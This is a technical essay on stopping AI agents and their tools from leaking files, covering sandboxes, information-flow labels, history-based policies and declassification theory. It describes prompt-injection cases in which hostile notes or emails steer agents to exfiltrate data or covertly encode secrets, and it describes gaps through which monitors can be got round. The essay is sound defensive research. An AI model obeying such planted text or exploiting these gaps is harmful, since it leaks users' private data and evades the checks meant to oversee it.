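Their program, ToFu, sends each tool large numbers of hostile arguments. For Python servers, it records every file the tool opens and checks whether the file is inside the permitted directory. It can't do this for JavaScript servers, so there it checks whether the tool accepted an argument it should have refused. Ordinary testing programs look for crashes and would miss these bugs, because a tool that reads the wrong file usually returns normally.

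Ananto and colleagues reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 253 bugs in 118 of the 273 servers. Of these bugs, 64 involved paths. The other two large groups have little to do with the read clause. In 115 bugs, tools repeated dangerous input in their output, and in 58, a caller could insert false lines into a log.

Path bugs were common in servers that open a file named by the caller, including note stores. A server for the note-taking program Obsidian followed a test path out of its notes folder on the researchers' machine. Another server deleted files outside its workspace. The researchers recommend running such tests in a sandbox, and ran theirs under bubblewrap with a read-only view of the machine's files.

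The count of 64 path bugs is probably too low for these servers. ToFu spent only a minute on most tools, could not test functions that needed a login, and doesn't detect file-system races. Three runs with the same settings each produced about 430 unconfirmed bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three, so one run that finds no bugs doesn't show that a server is safe.

ToFu uses a language model to read each tool's description and choose suitable tests. When the researchers left out that step in one experiment, the number of suspected path bugs fell from about 100 to zero, which shows how little of the rule is in a form that a program can check. The schema may define an argument only as a string. Often, only the description specifies that the string must name a file in a particular folder, and many servers never check that it does.

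### Why coding agents can read so much

Coding agents already run commands in sandboxes that could restrict reads, but some popular agents leave reads almost unrestricted by default. Zed's defaults, which resemble those of Codex, let commands read most of the file system but write only in the open project and a temporary location. Zed also protects Git's data from changes and blocks the network until the user approves access.

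A user can deny reads of particular paths in a Codex profile. Zed's saved sandbox permissions let the user add places to write, but they have no entry for reads.

OpenClaw can be stricter. When its sandbox is on, the operator chooses whether sandboxed commands get no access, read-only access or full access to the agent's workspace, and mounts any other folders those commands need. When the sandbox is off, commands normally run directly on the user's machine.

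Broad read access is mainly a convenience. A command that compiles a project may read hundreds of files outside it, such as the compiler, shared libraries, downloaded packages in the user's home directory, Git's settings and the certificates for secure connections. These files are in different places on different laptops. If a list of readable files omits one, the developer may see a puzzling build error instead of a clear refusal. A list of writable places is much shorter, because most commands need to write only to the project and a temporary directory.

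A write can do damage immediately, while a read does harm only if the data leaves the sandbox. Cutting off network access blocks one way for that to happen.

A list of forbidden files protects only the files that somebody thought to include. Taking away the agent's file-reading tool doesn't protect the rest if the agent has a shell, because it can still print any file that the shell can open. OpenClaw's tool rules, for example, match tools by name, and its documentation warns that denying the tools for writing and editing doesn't make shell commands read-only.

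Strict reads are much more practical for the notes tool, because it is one program with one job. Its developer can identify the libraries it needs and package copies of them in a container image. The tool then reads its libraries from the image and its data from /srv/notes, and needs nothing else from the company's machine.

### When another program does the reading

A process confined to /srv/notes could still obtain the payroll if a program with wider rights read it at the process's request. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy.

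Ananto and colleagues describe a tool that takes screenshots of web pages by passing the address it receives to a browser, which can also display local files. When given the address of a local file, the tool returned a picture of the file's contents, although its own code never opened the file. ToFu found the bug because the tool had accepted an address that wasn't a web page. It classified the bug as a forged network request, so a count of path bugs can miss such reads. A mount that covered both the tool and its browser would have prevented the read, but a browser already running outside the sandbox could still have read the user's files.

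The service that manages Docker containers can expose even more. Programs send it commands through a socket, a local connection point that looks like a file. The service normally has administrator rights and can start a new container with any of the machine's directories mounted inside. OpenClaw's documentation therefore warns that mounting this socket in a sandbox effectively hands over control of the machine. Zed prevents sandboxed commands from opening such sockets.

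A deputy can also leak a file through error messages. One of the Git flaws that Help Net Security reported was in fast-import, a command that loads a project's history from a stream of data. Two of its options could read arbitrary files and might reveal their contents this way. If a service imported histories for other people, a hostile stream could have made Git read the service's own files.

The agent can be the deputy too, as in the NSA's example of the stolen WhatsApp messages. If the agent also has a general file tool that can open the payroll, text returned by the notes tool might lead the agent to call that file tool, even though the notes tool itself reads only from /srv/notes. Cyata advised users to review which MCP servers they combine, particularly when an agent has both Git and file access. To keep the payroll from the agent altogether, the company has to limit every tool the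 agent can use.

If the notes tool needs a helper, the safest design is for the helper to accept an open file handle instead of a path. The tool can pass only handles it already holds, so the helper doesn't use its own wider rights to find the file. If the company can't change the helper, it can run the helper in the same sandbox as the tool or block the connection between them.

Isolation can therefore enforce the read clause, as long as the boundary is a handle or a mount rather than a check on the path string. For the notes tool, the company can put /srv/notes on a separate file system, mount it read-only beside the packaged libraries, and provide no connection except the pipe for the result. A request for the payroll then fails even if the tool's path check is wrong or missing. The tool can still read a password that somebody typed into a note, because the note is in the permitted directory.

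## Following data by its content and history

Suppose Ben, a company employee, pastes the billing system's password into a note about an invoice and saves the note in /srv/notes. The rest of the note is ordinary work, and its path doesn't distinguish it from the other notes there. To protect the password, the company needs a rule based on what a file contains or where its contents go next.

A sandbox can inspect each file when the tool asks for it and refuse the read if the contents break a rule. Alternatively, it can attach a label to the data that records who may receive it, and keep the label attached as the agent copies and combines the data. A label can protect a password that an inspector would fail to recognise, but somebody has to set the label correctly.

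### Inspecting a file before the tool gets it

The simplest inspector is a pattern matcher, like the redactor in the *L3M* harness. It is ordinary code, so instructions in a hostile note have no effect on it. It will find a key that starts with a well-known prefix but miss "the billing login is still the name of Carl's dog". A language model could catch that sentence, but the text it checks may also contain instructions aimed at it.

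*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty with two language models. One, the worker, does the user's task, and the other, called the digital twin, decides which files the worker may open. The worker starts with only file names and asks the twin for access to each file it needs. If the twin agrees, Pincer adds the worker's account to the file's access list, and the kernel enforces the decision until the task ends. A hijacked worker can't bypass this restriction by hiding a read inside a Python script, because the script runs under the same account.

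The twin bases its decision on the user's past requests and approvals, and on which files earlier tasks used. It has no access to the files' contents, because an attacker may have written them, and a hijacked twin could open everything. File names can also mislead it. For example, an attacker could add taxreturn2025-corrected.txt to a shared code repository and wait until the user wants a summary of their tax documents. Pincer therefore replaces each part of a path with a random-looking code. The codes stay consistent, so the twin can still identify files that share a directory.

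With so little information, the twin can't apply a rule like "allow the read only if the file contains no secrets". Pincer therefore has the twin vote more than once. One vote uses only the protected information. Another also uses the file's contents, the worker's reason for requesting the file and the session's earlier requests. A third uses a list of likely files that the twin drew up when the user's request arrived, which helps to catch tasks that grow beyond what the user wanted. The worker gets the file only if every vote is yes.

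Rathee and colleagues prove that hostile contents therefore can't lead to access that the protected vote would refuse. But the proof doesn't help with Ben's password, because there are no grounds for the protected vote to refuse an ordinary-looking note in /srv/notes. Only the vote that reads the note can stop the worker, and a sentence in the note or the reason a hijacked worker gives can influence that vote.

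The researchers tested Pincer on two invented users, a software developer and a litigator, with 138 attacks and 161 ordinary tasks. In 25 of the attacks, the closest case to Ben's note, a file's contents didn't match its name, such as credentials in a file with a harmless name. For the developer, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the worker obtained the forbidden file in 28% of the attacks where it requested the file. With a single judge that read the contents and followed general safety rules, the rate was 49%. For the litigator, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the figures were 8% and 31%. Pincer granted about 90% of legitimate requests, compared with 98% and 94% for the single judge, and used two to three times as many tokens as the simpler judges.

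The separate votes help a good deal, but Pincer still fails in a quarter of attempts, so it shouldn't be relied on alone, and Rathee and colleagues present it as one layer among several. Its permissions are also coarse, so if the twin refuses access to Ben's note, the agent loses the invoice along with the password. Once granted, access lasts for the whole task, so the worker can also read a password that Ben adds five minutes later. Pincer also can't detect whether the worker copies the note into another file.

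### Labels that follow the data

Access controls decide who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) addresses this weakness with a model in which every file, variable and user has a label, and a rule determines whether information may flow from one label to another.

A label can simply be the set of people who may read something. Suppose Ana and Ben may read one note, and Ben and Carl may read another. The agent uses both to write a plan for the week. Ana shouldn't see the plan, because it may contain something from the second note, and Carl shouldn't see it because of the first. Only Ben may read both notes, so only he may read the plan:

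{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carl} = {Ben}

Combined data gets a label called the join of the original labels. When labels are sets of permitted readers, the join is their intersection. Data labeled S may go to a group of recipients R only if everyone in R is also in S.

Labels that work this way form a lattice, which means that some labels are stricter than others and that for any two labels there is a least strict label that is at least as strict as both. An empty set of readers would also have protected the two notes, but it would have kept the plan from Ben unnecessarily. Denning shows that if every step obeys the flow rule, any sequence of steps does too. A monitor can therefore check one operation at a time without predicting what the agent will do later.

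The hard part is noticing every flow, because information can move without anyone copying it. Denning uses a short program by Fenton, another early researcher on the subject, to show this. Here, a is a secret that is either true or false, and b and c start out public:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

A simple monitor marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it. If a is true, the second line does nothing, so c stays false and public. The third line then sets b to true, and b stays public because c is public. If a is false, the second line sets c to true and the monitor marks c as secret. The third line then does nothing, so b stays false and public. In both cases, b ends up equal to a but is still labeled public.

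Denning calls this an implicit flow. In her remedy, a compiler analyses the program before it runs and adds the missing label changes, including those for lines that don't run. A language model has no such lines for a compiler to analyse, so agent designers have to accept weaker guarantees.

### FIDES: labels in an agent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES, in which each piece of data has one label for who may read it and another for whether it is trusted. Tools label either a whole result or single fields within it. Nobody can say exactly which parts of its input a model used, so whatever the model writes gets the join of the labels on everything in its context, the text it has read so far.

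Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. An action with consequences, such as a payment, requires a trusted context. The agent may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. If the agent has read both notes from the example, it can email the plan to Ben but not to Ana, regardless of any instructions in a hostile note.

If the agent read every result directly, a single untrusted email would block most of its later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing such a result in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, for example, the agent proceeds as follows:

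1. It calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the emails in a variable.
2. It passes the variable to a second model, which has no tools. This model writes the summary, and FIDES stores that in another variable.
3. It calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the summary's variable, and FIDES fills in the text.

The main model never reads the emails, so they can't change who receives the message, but they can still affect its content. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the second model to write an empty summary.

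The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which pairs 97 tasks in simulated workplaces with 36 attacker goals. Without FIDES, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. With label checks on, no attack got past the policy. AgentDojo's scoring still counted a few attacks as successful, but in those cases FIDES had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had only altered some text.

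The checks also blocked legitimate work. This table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Variables recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy allowed most actions anyway and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel figure for FIDES to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But some failures had nothing to do with the model. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

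These results are stronger evidence about trust than about secrecy, because in the tests FIDES hid data in variables only when the data was untrusted, not when it was confidential. FIDES also does not address implicit flows. For example, if an agent opens the travel tool only when a note mentions a trip, anyone who can see the call learns about the trip. A stronger property, noninterference, requires that changing the protected data changes nothing an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive, because it would essentially rule out every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read secrets.

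### Why labels keep getting stricter

Suppose the agent now reads a third note, which only Carl and Dana may read. The agent's context had the label {Ben}, and {Ben} ∩ {Carl, Dana} is empty, so the agent can't send its plan to anyone, even if every word of the plan came from the first note.

A join is never less strict than the labels that went into it, so reading more data can never widen the set of people allowed to see the result. Denning already described systems in which a process's label could only rise. The problem is worse for agents, because they collect everything they read in one text and work from it for a long time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that such defences reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

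One way to slow the tightening is to work out which messages influenced the model's answer and regenerate it from those alone. Costa and colleagues mention this but didn't use it. Kolluri and colleagues instead built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies. In FIDES, the model often ran into rules it didn't know about. Prudentia also requires the model to explain, before opening a variable, why it needs the contents and which tools it plans to call next. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help.

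Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Together, these changes cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

The user can't relax a secrecy label in the same way. Kolluri and colleagues left out that option because whether it is appropriate to release private information depends heavily on the situation. The user has to approve each message instead, which could mean a lot of approvals for the company's notes, where secrecy is the main concern.

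### Who sets the labels

A label is useful only if it was correct to begin with. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language for agents and a monitor whose core they verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In their example, an agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice once. A function named Sanitize selects the approved fields, and the monitor labels the function's output Public while the report stays Confidential. The agent refers to stored values by handles, so it can't submit the report and claim it is that output.

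Even in this small example, labels alone would let the agent send Alice any Public text, so the policy also required the message to come from Sanitize. The agent could still run Sanitize on an attacker's document and send her the result. Shivakumar and colleagues prevented this with a second rule, which restricts where Sanitize gets its input.

All of this depends on labels that the application's developers supply. The paper doesn't cover how to label arbitrary content, and its proofs assume that functions like Sanitize work correctly. If the company registers everything in /srv/notes as Internal, Agenra will treat Ben's password as Internal too.

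Some labels, such as who may read a piece of data, are easy to obtain. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its readers, and a company could take a note's readers from the file's access list. It is harder to judge whether data can be trusted. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't do the same because it has no list of the attacks it will face.

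FIDES and Prudentia trust the tools' code, so a malicious notes tool could attach any label to its results. The company could have a separate program label the results, but that program would need a record of which notes the tool had read. Without one, it would have to label the results as if the tool had read every note in the directory, and probably very few people are allowed to read them all.

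The company could also run a scanner that looks for passwords and gives them a stricter label. This brings back the mistakes of inspection, but they do less harm here. If the scanner misses Ben's password, the password still has the note's label, so the agent can't send it to anyone who isn't allowed to read the note.

### Rules about what the agent has already done

A company that can't label each file can still restrict an agent based on a record of its actions. For example, it might bar an agent that has read anything in the customer directory from contacting the outside world. This requires only a list of sensitive directories and a monitor that records every read.

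AWS's Strands Box, released in October 2026, supports rules of this kind. It runs an agent inside the macOS sandbox Seatbelt and sends the agent's actions through four checkpoints. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* lists them as an interpreter for shell commands, another for Python, a broker for MCP servers and a gateway for network traffic. All four write to a shared history, so a rule can cut off web requests once the agent has opened a file in the customer directory, whether it used the shell or Python. The checkpoints refuse any action that no rule permits.

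The rules are in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in August. It extends Cedar, an earlier AWS language that judges each request on its own. Cedar can express a limit on the size of a refund, but a rule like Brooker's "only one refund can be issued per order" depends on earlier refunds. For the company, a Dogwood rule modelled on the example in AWS's *Temporal policies* might look like this:

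```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
  AgentCore::Action::"ReadNote"::response{
    input.folder: "customers"
  }
};
```

It forbids the agent to send email if it has successfully read a note from the customers folder in the past 24 hours.

A rule that depends on past events can fail when events overlap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 limit on an agent's transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the agent can start three transfers of $2,000 at once, and all three go through because none has finished yet. A rule that adds up requested transfers stops the third. Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on rules about history, so a developer can't use it to check what a set of such rules allows.

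In AgentCore, the AWS cloud service that also uses Dogwood, the history covers only one session, and a rule can look back at most 24 hours. The caller chooses the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. An agent could therefore save customer data in one session and send it in the next, unless another rule prevented that.

Strands Box has a gap closer to the notes example. The operator can use a settings file to give the agent direct access to some files. The operating system controls access to those files, but reads of them bypass the policy engine and aren't recorded in its history. If the company grants /srv/notes this way, the agent can read a customer's note and then make a web request, and the rule about customer data won't apply. To close the gap, the operator has to leave the directory out of the direct grants, so the agent can reach it only through the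 interpreters.

Those interpreters then become part of the trusted computing base, extra code that the kernel's path check doesn't need. Brooker, who wrote AWS's companion post on the design, says that Strands Box has more code to trust than simpler sandboxes and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy.

A history rule works like a single label on the whole agent. It doesn't distinguish a web request that contains a customer's phone number from one that checks the weather, so it blocks both.

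### The Fenced Summariser

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves what a rule like this can guarantee. In one example, Alice wants a summary of an email. Her agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. It can also fetch web pages, which this task doesn't require. An attacker's email tells the agent to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number added to the end. An agent that Dongol calls the Leaky Summariser follows this instruction. Another, the Fenced Summariser, has a monitor that removes the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the attempt.

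Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. This definition allows useful disclosures. If Alice wants her calendar sent to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker can get it by requesting a meeting, so a prompt injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing extra.

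Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the first untrusted read, its monitor has permanently removed every tool that an injection could call. If the agent reads the email and then a secret before the monitor removes its sending tool, an injection can send the secret. Removing the tool between the two reads is still too late, because the agent may remember other private data from earlier.

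The proof, which Dongol checked by machine, assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the secret doesn't affect when the model obeys. It also covers only agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. Most agents in use choose each call as they go, so the proof doesn't apply to them, although removing the fetching tool would stop that particular leak there too.

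A fence makes some tasks impossible. An agent can't answer an email it has read if it has lost its sending tool. Dongol's definition doesn't account for this loss, because the imaginary agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. A monitor that refused every call would therefore count as perfectly secure under this definition.

Letting the user approve individual messages restores some of the lost function, but each approval has to cover the exact text of the message. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply and the monitor then allows the next message, whatever it contains. An injection uses up that approval by sending private data, and Alice's own reply is never sent.

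With a fence, the company's agent could read the notes and show Ben a plan for his week, but it couldn't email him the plan. Labels would allow that email. Neither method enforces the return clause. The fence acts only after the agent has received the text, and a summary of a note gets the same label as a full copy because both come from the same data.

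## What "only a summary" could mean

To enforce the return clause, the company needs a definition of "summary" that a program can apply to distinguish a summary from a full copy. Several definitions that look workable fail on awkward outputs.

### Five definitions

Under the simplest definition, a summary is shorter than its source. The checker counts the words in the output and compares that number with the note's word count, which is all it needs to know about the note.

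A summary could also be any output that fits a schema, such as one text field of at most 200 characters. The checker then needs only the output and the schema, not the notes.

The company could instead define a summary by what it leaves out. If the output must not contain any listed secret, the checker needs the output and the list. Somebody has to keep that list current, and the list becomes a file worth stealing. For example, it might hold the billing password and the names of common illnesses, which the checker would look for as exact matches. If the output must not contain copied passages, the checker needs the full text of the notes, and might reject any output that shares eight consecutive words with a note.

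The last definition depends on where the output came from. The owner of the notes approves a function, a procedure that turns notes into an output, and whatever it returns counts as a summary. The function could be a short program that copies each project's name, status and next meeting date from fixed lines at the top of its note, or a language model instructed to summarise the notes. To apply this test, the checker must either run the function on the notes or have a reliable record that the output came from it.

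### Five awkward outputs

Each of these outputs comes from a note in /srv/notes. All the notes are about a page long, except the one about Ferris.

- **Password:** Ben's note about an invoice contains the billing password. The output is the password and nothing else.
- **One-line note:** A note reads "Ferris contract cancelled". The output is "The Ferris contract is off".
- **Diagnosis:** A note about working hours mentions that Dana has diabetes. The output is "Dana needs a break at eleven to check her blood sugar".
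- **False summary:** A note records that the Harlow project is three weeks late. The output is "Harlow is on schedule".
- **Coded sentence:** The output is "The team made good progress this week", which is true. But the tool writes "good" if the billing password starts with a letter and "steady" if it starts with a digit.

| Definition | Password | One-line note | Diagnosis | False summary | Coded sentence |
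|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the note | Admits | Rejects | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| One text field, 200 characters | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| No listed secrets | Rejects | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| No copied passages | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Approved function: the short program | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
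| Approved function: a language model | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits |

The last row assumes that the model wrote the output, since a model can write any of these sentences. The company would want to stop everything except the Ferris summary, which contains information the agent needs, but none of the definitions does that.

A password is shorter than almost any note that contains it, fits in a text field and is only one word long. Tightening the copying test wouldn't help much, because a checker that rejected every word shared with the note would also reject any summary that named a project. The list catches the password only if somebody has added it, which probably hasn't happened if Ben pasted it into the note this morning.

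Every accurate summary of the Ferris note reveals the whole note, so summarising it protects nothing. The length test rejects this rewording only because it has five words and the note has three. An exact copy would pass the copying test because the note has fewer than eight words.

Dana's illness gets past the list because the output doesn't name it. Tools that remove names and other identifiers often fail in a similar way. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who uses three known facts about a patient to find that patient's record in a cleaned medical dataset. A commercial removal tool from Microsoft's Azure failed to protect 74% of the information. Rewording doesn't reliably help either. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that people trying to edit personal clues out of their own text most often paraphrased, and that paraphrasing often left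 the clue in place.

A language model could search for a secret's meaning instead of its wording, and it would probably notice the blood sugar. It would have more trouble with a clue that depends on what the reader already knows. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes words such as "medical" from somebody's availability, even though the pattern of free and busy hours may still reveal the reason.

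The company could also tell the summariser to leave out personal details. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, tried this on medical and legal documents with six now-old models. The models often included personal details anyway, much more often than doctors who wrote summaries for comparison. Training the models on examples reduced the leaks considerably.

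No checker can catch the coded sentence by reading it, because an honest tool could write the same words. A model may also leak information in a similar way unintentionally. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. Another copy of the model then guessed which of two stories went with a given word. The word never appeared in any story, yet the guesses were right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

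When Holtzman and West told the writers to avoid everything associated with the word, most models steered so far from it that the guesser usually picked the wrong story. Anyone who reversed the guesses could therefore still identify the word. Short jokes and most models' essays carried no detectable trace of it, so a two-line project summary probably leaks less in this way than a story does.

But routine text can also contain such traces. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a classifier to infer facts about a user, such as health conditions, from an assistant's ordinary replies. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it found 14% of the true facts. A model without this training found 8%.

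### Noninterference rules out every useful summary

The strictest return clause would require noninterference, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive for agents. The property has an exact definition and goes back to Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982).

For the notes tool, let N be the contents of the notes, q the agent's request and T(N, q) everything the agent receives in return. The tool satisfies noninterference if, for every request q and any two sets of notes N and N′,

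T(N, q) = T(N′, q)

If the tool involves chance, as a language model usually does, the two sides must have the same probability distribution. The condition compares two runs, so a monitor that watches a single run can't check it directly.

Let N′ be an empty directory. Noninterference then requires that the agent receive exactly what it would have received if the staff had never written a note. If the agent can learn from a summary whether the Harlow project is late, the output must differ between a directory in which the project is late and one in which it is on time. One such pair is enough to violate noninterference. The output "there are three notes" also violates it, because an empty directory would give a different count.

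*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a check that comes close to this standard. A language model is given the protected records and a proposed output, and allows the output only if its meaning is unrelated to the records. That suits an assistant that must keep one person's records out of its replies to somebody else. But the notes tool couldn't return anything useful under this check, because a good summary of the notes must be related to them.

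The return clause therefore has to let the notes influence the output in some ways but not others. That makes it a rule about declassification, the deliberate release of some information derived from protected data.

### A complete rule for the notes tool

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, classify release policies by four questions: what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when. "Only summaries" gives a vague answer to the question of what and ignores the rest. A complete policy for the notes tool might read:

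> When a staff member starts a planning session, the release program may send that session the name, status (on time or late) and next meeting date of each project whose notes the person may read. It may do this at most once a day for each person. Only the office manager may change these terms. Nothing else derived from the notes may leave the sandbox.

The release program is the short program from the table, with two additions. It accepts project names only from the company's own list, so nobody can hide a password in that field, and it is the only part of the tool whose output reaches the agent.

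**What.** Write f(N) for the names, statuses and dates that the policy allows. The tool reveals no more than these if, for every request q and any two sets of notes N and N′,

if f(N) = f(N′), then T(N, q) = T(N′, q)

In other words, somebody who already knows f(N) learns nothing more from the tool. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate this kind of condition with a program that may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even. The program must behave identically for 4 and 10, but may behave differently for 4 and 5. The condition would be noninterference again if f returned the same value for all notes, and it would forbid nothing if f returned the notes themselves.

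Two directories that differ only in Ben's password have the same f(N), so the tool must return the same output for both. The output therefore can't include the password or a paraphrase of it, and the choice between "good" and "steady" can't depend on it. The condition can exclude the coded sentence because it restricts how the output varies with the notes, which nobody can see by reading one output.

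A policy can specify exactly how much information to release and still fail if an attacker chooses which information. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that releases at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits asks for different ones each time and collects the whole number. A rule that let the agent request any two sentences from a note would have the same weakness. Under the company's policy, the office manager sets the terms in advance, and neither the agent nor the tool's author can change them.

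**Where.** The release happens in one program and goes to one session. Every other way out of the sandbox, including error messages and logs, must satisfy plain noninterference. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise relies on a small piece of trusted code for release. A model may propose a value, such as a file path or a time interval, but the trusted code checks it and issues it for one use. Free-text explanations can't be issued this way. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) can release protected text to the user instead of the agent, which sees only a placeholder.

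The company may also care where the information goes next. Xu and colleagues attach a contract to each message between agents. The contract specifies the message's purpose, recipient, permitted fields and expiry time, where it may travel, and whether an agent may store it. They compared contracts with a filter that released the same short text without one. The filter let through 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding and storage, because it had no control over them. With contracts the figure was 0.4%, and 99.6% of permitted deliveries still arrived. The contracts work only where a monitor handles every later step, so they can't control what someone outside the company does with the project's status after receiving it by email.

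The policy allows one release a day, so a manipulated agent can't request the list every minute and work out from the changes who has just edited which note. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes stricter approvals, each for a single release of an exact text to one destination. Each approval is also tied to particular versions of the source data and the policy, so one for Monday's notes wouldn't cover Tuesday's.

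Dongol shows that even approving the exact text can leak information through timing. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and an injection makes her agent try to send some private data before the reply goes out. The monitor allows this only if the data matches the approved reply word for word. The recipient sees the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the texts match. An attacker who can time the messages learns whether the two texts are the same.

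### An attacker shouldn't influence the release

A release policy also has to hold against someone trying to extract more than it allows. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, proposed a test that compares two attackers. A passive attacker only observes what the system releases, while an active attacker can also change part of the system, such as some of its input. Declassification is robust if the active attacker learns no more about the secrets than the passive one.

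Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain the idea with a short program, in which z is secret and y is public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can set x decides whether the release happens, and one who can copy a different secret into z decides what the program releases. If the attacker can do neither, the release is robust, even though the program violates noninterference.

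For the notes tool, let s be the secrets in the notes and h everything the attacker controls, and write T(s, h) for what the agent receives. Leaving aside programs that never finish, the tool is robust if, for any secrets s and s′ and any attacker inputs h and h′,

if T(s, h) = T(s′, h), then T(s, h′) = T(s′, h′)

So if one input doesn't let the attacker distinguish two possible secrets, no other input may do so.

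Suppose a language model writes the summaries. Let h be the outsider's meeting invitation without its instruction to copy out neighbouring files, and let h′ be the invitation with that instruction. Given h, the model leaves out login details, so its summary is the same whatever the billing password is. If the model obeys the instruction in h′, the summary changes with the password, and the tool isn't robust.

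The person who saved the invitation may never have seen the instruction. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) reviews research on documents in which a person sees something different from what a program reads. For example, a web page can contain an invisible comment, or a font can display one letter in place of another. In some of these studies, hidden instructions changed the scores that models gave to academic papers.

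The output of such an attack may look harmless. Fairoze and colleagues used prompt injection to make a personal assistant encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in a feature of its replies that they had chosen beforehand. With Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered the first digit in 97% of trials, and the other eight digits in 77% of those trials. When they asked for the number directly, the model never gave it.

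The release can also go wrong when no note contains hostile text, because the agent words the request. Suppose the agent reads a hostile web page and then asks the notes tool to "summarise Ben's invoice note, including how to log in". A faithful summary that answers this request contains the password. The attacker's input h therefore includes the request as well as any hostile text in the notes.

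The company's release program resists both attacks. It doesn't follow instructions in the notes, and the agent can't word a request to it, because the login system sends it the identity of the person whose session has started. But an outsider who can get text into the notes could still add a false status line that hides the true one. Even this breaks robustness under the strict definition, because the output then depends on whether Harlow is really late only when the false line is absent.

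Myers and colleagues accept that full robustness is too strict for many systems, so they define a weaker guarantee that lets a program endorse an untrusted value, which means treating it as trusted from then on. For instance, the company might let the agent choose a single project after the release program has checked that the project's name is on the list. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit step in their language for agents, so a reviewer can find every place where it happens. They also prove that endorsing a value doesn't weaken the language's separate guarantee about secrecy.

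Dongol's comparison with an agent that never obeys untrusted text avoids the work of writing a release policy for every task. Suppose the agent that may send out Alice's calendar also holds a private reset code from another task. An email that tells the agent to include the code causes a leak, because no genuine meeting request would have released it. The comparison would also count it as a leak if hostile text made the notes tool add Ben's password. But the comparison doesn't help the company decide what an unmanipulated model may put in a summary, because anything that model would reveal counts as part of the task.

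### Secrecy and accuracy

None of these conditions requires the output to be true. Suppose a bug in the release program swaps "late" and "on time". The output still depends only on the approved facts, so the notes stay as secret as before, but the agent plans the week around the wrong deadlines. Sabelfeld and Sands point out more generally that, under this kind of condition, approving a value for release also approves any reversible transformation of it. Conversely, a word-for-word copy of a note is perfectly accurate but keeps nothing in the note secret.

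A language model can get a summary wrong even when nobody is attacking it. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 67% of the conflicting documents faithfully, 32 percentage points below its rate for the documents it was expected to accept. On safety-related topics it mostly failed by refusing, which an agent would notice. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 47% of the conflicting documents on those topics.

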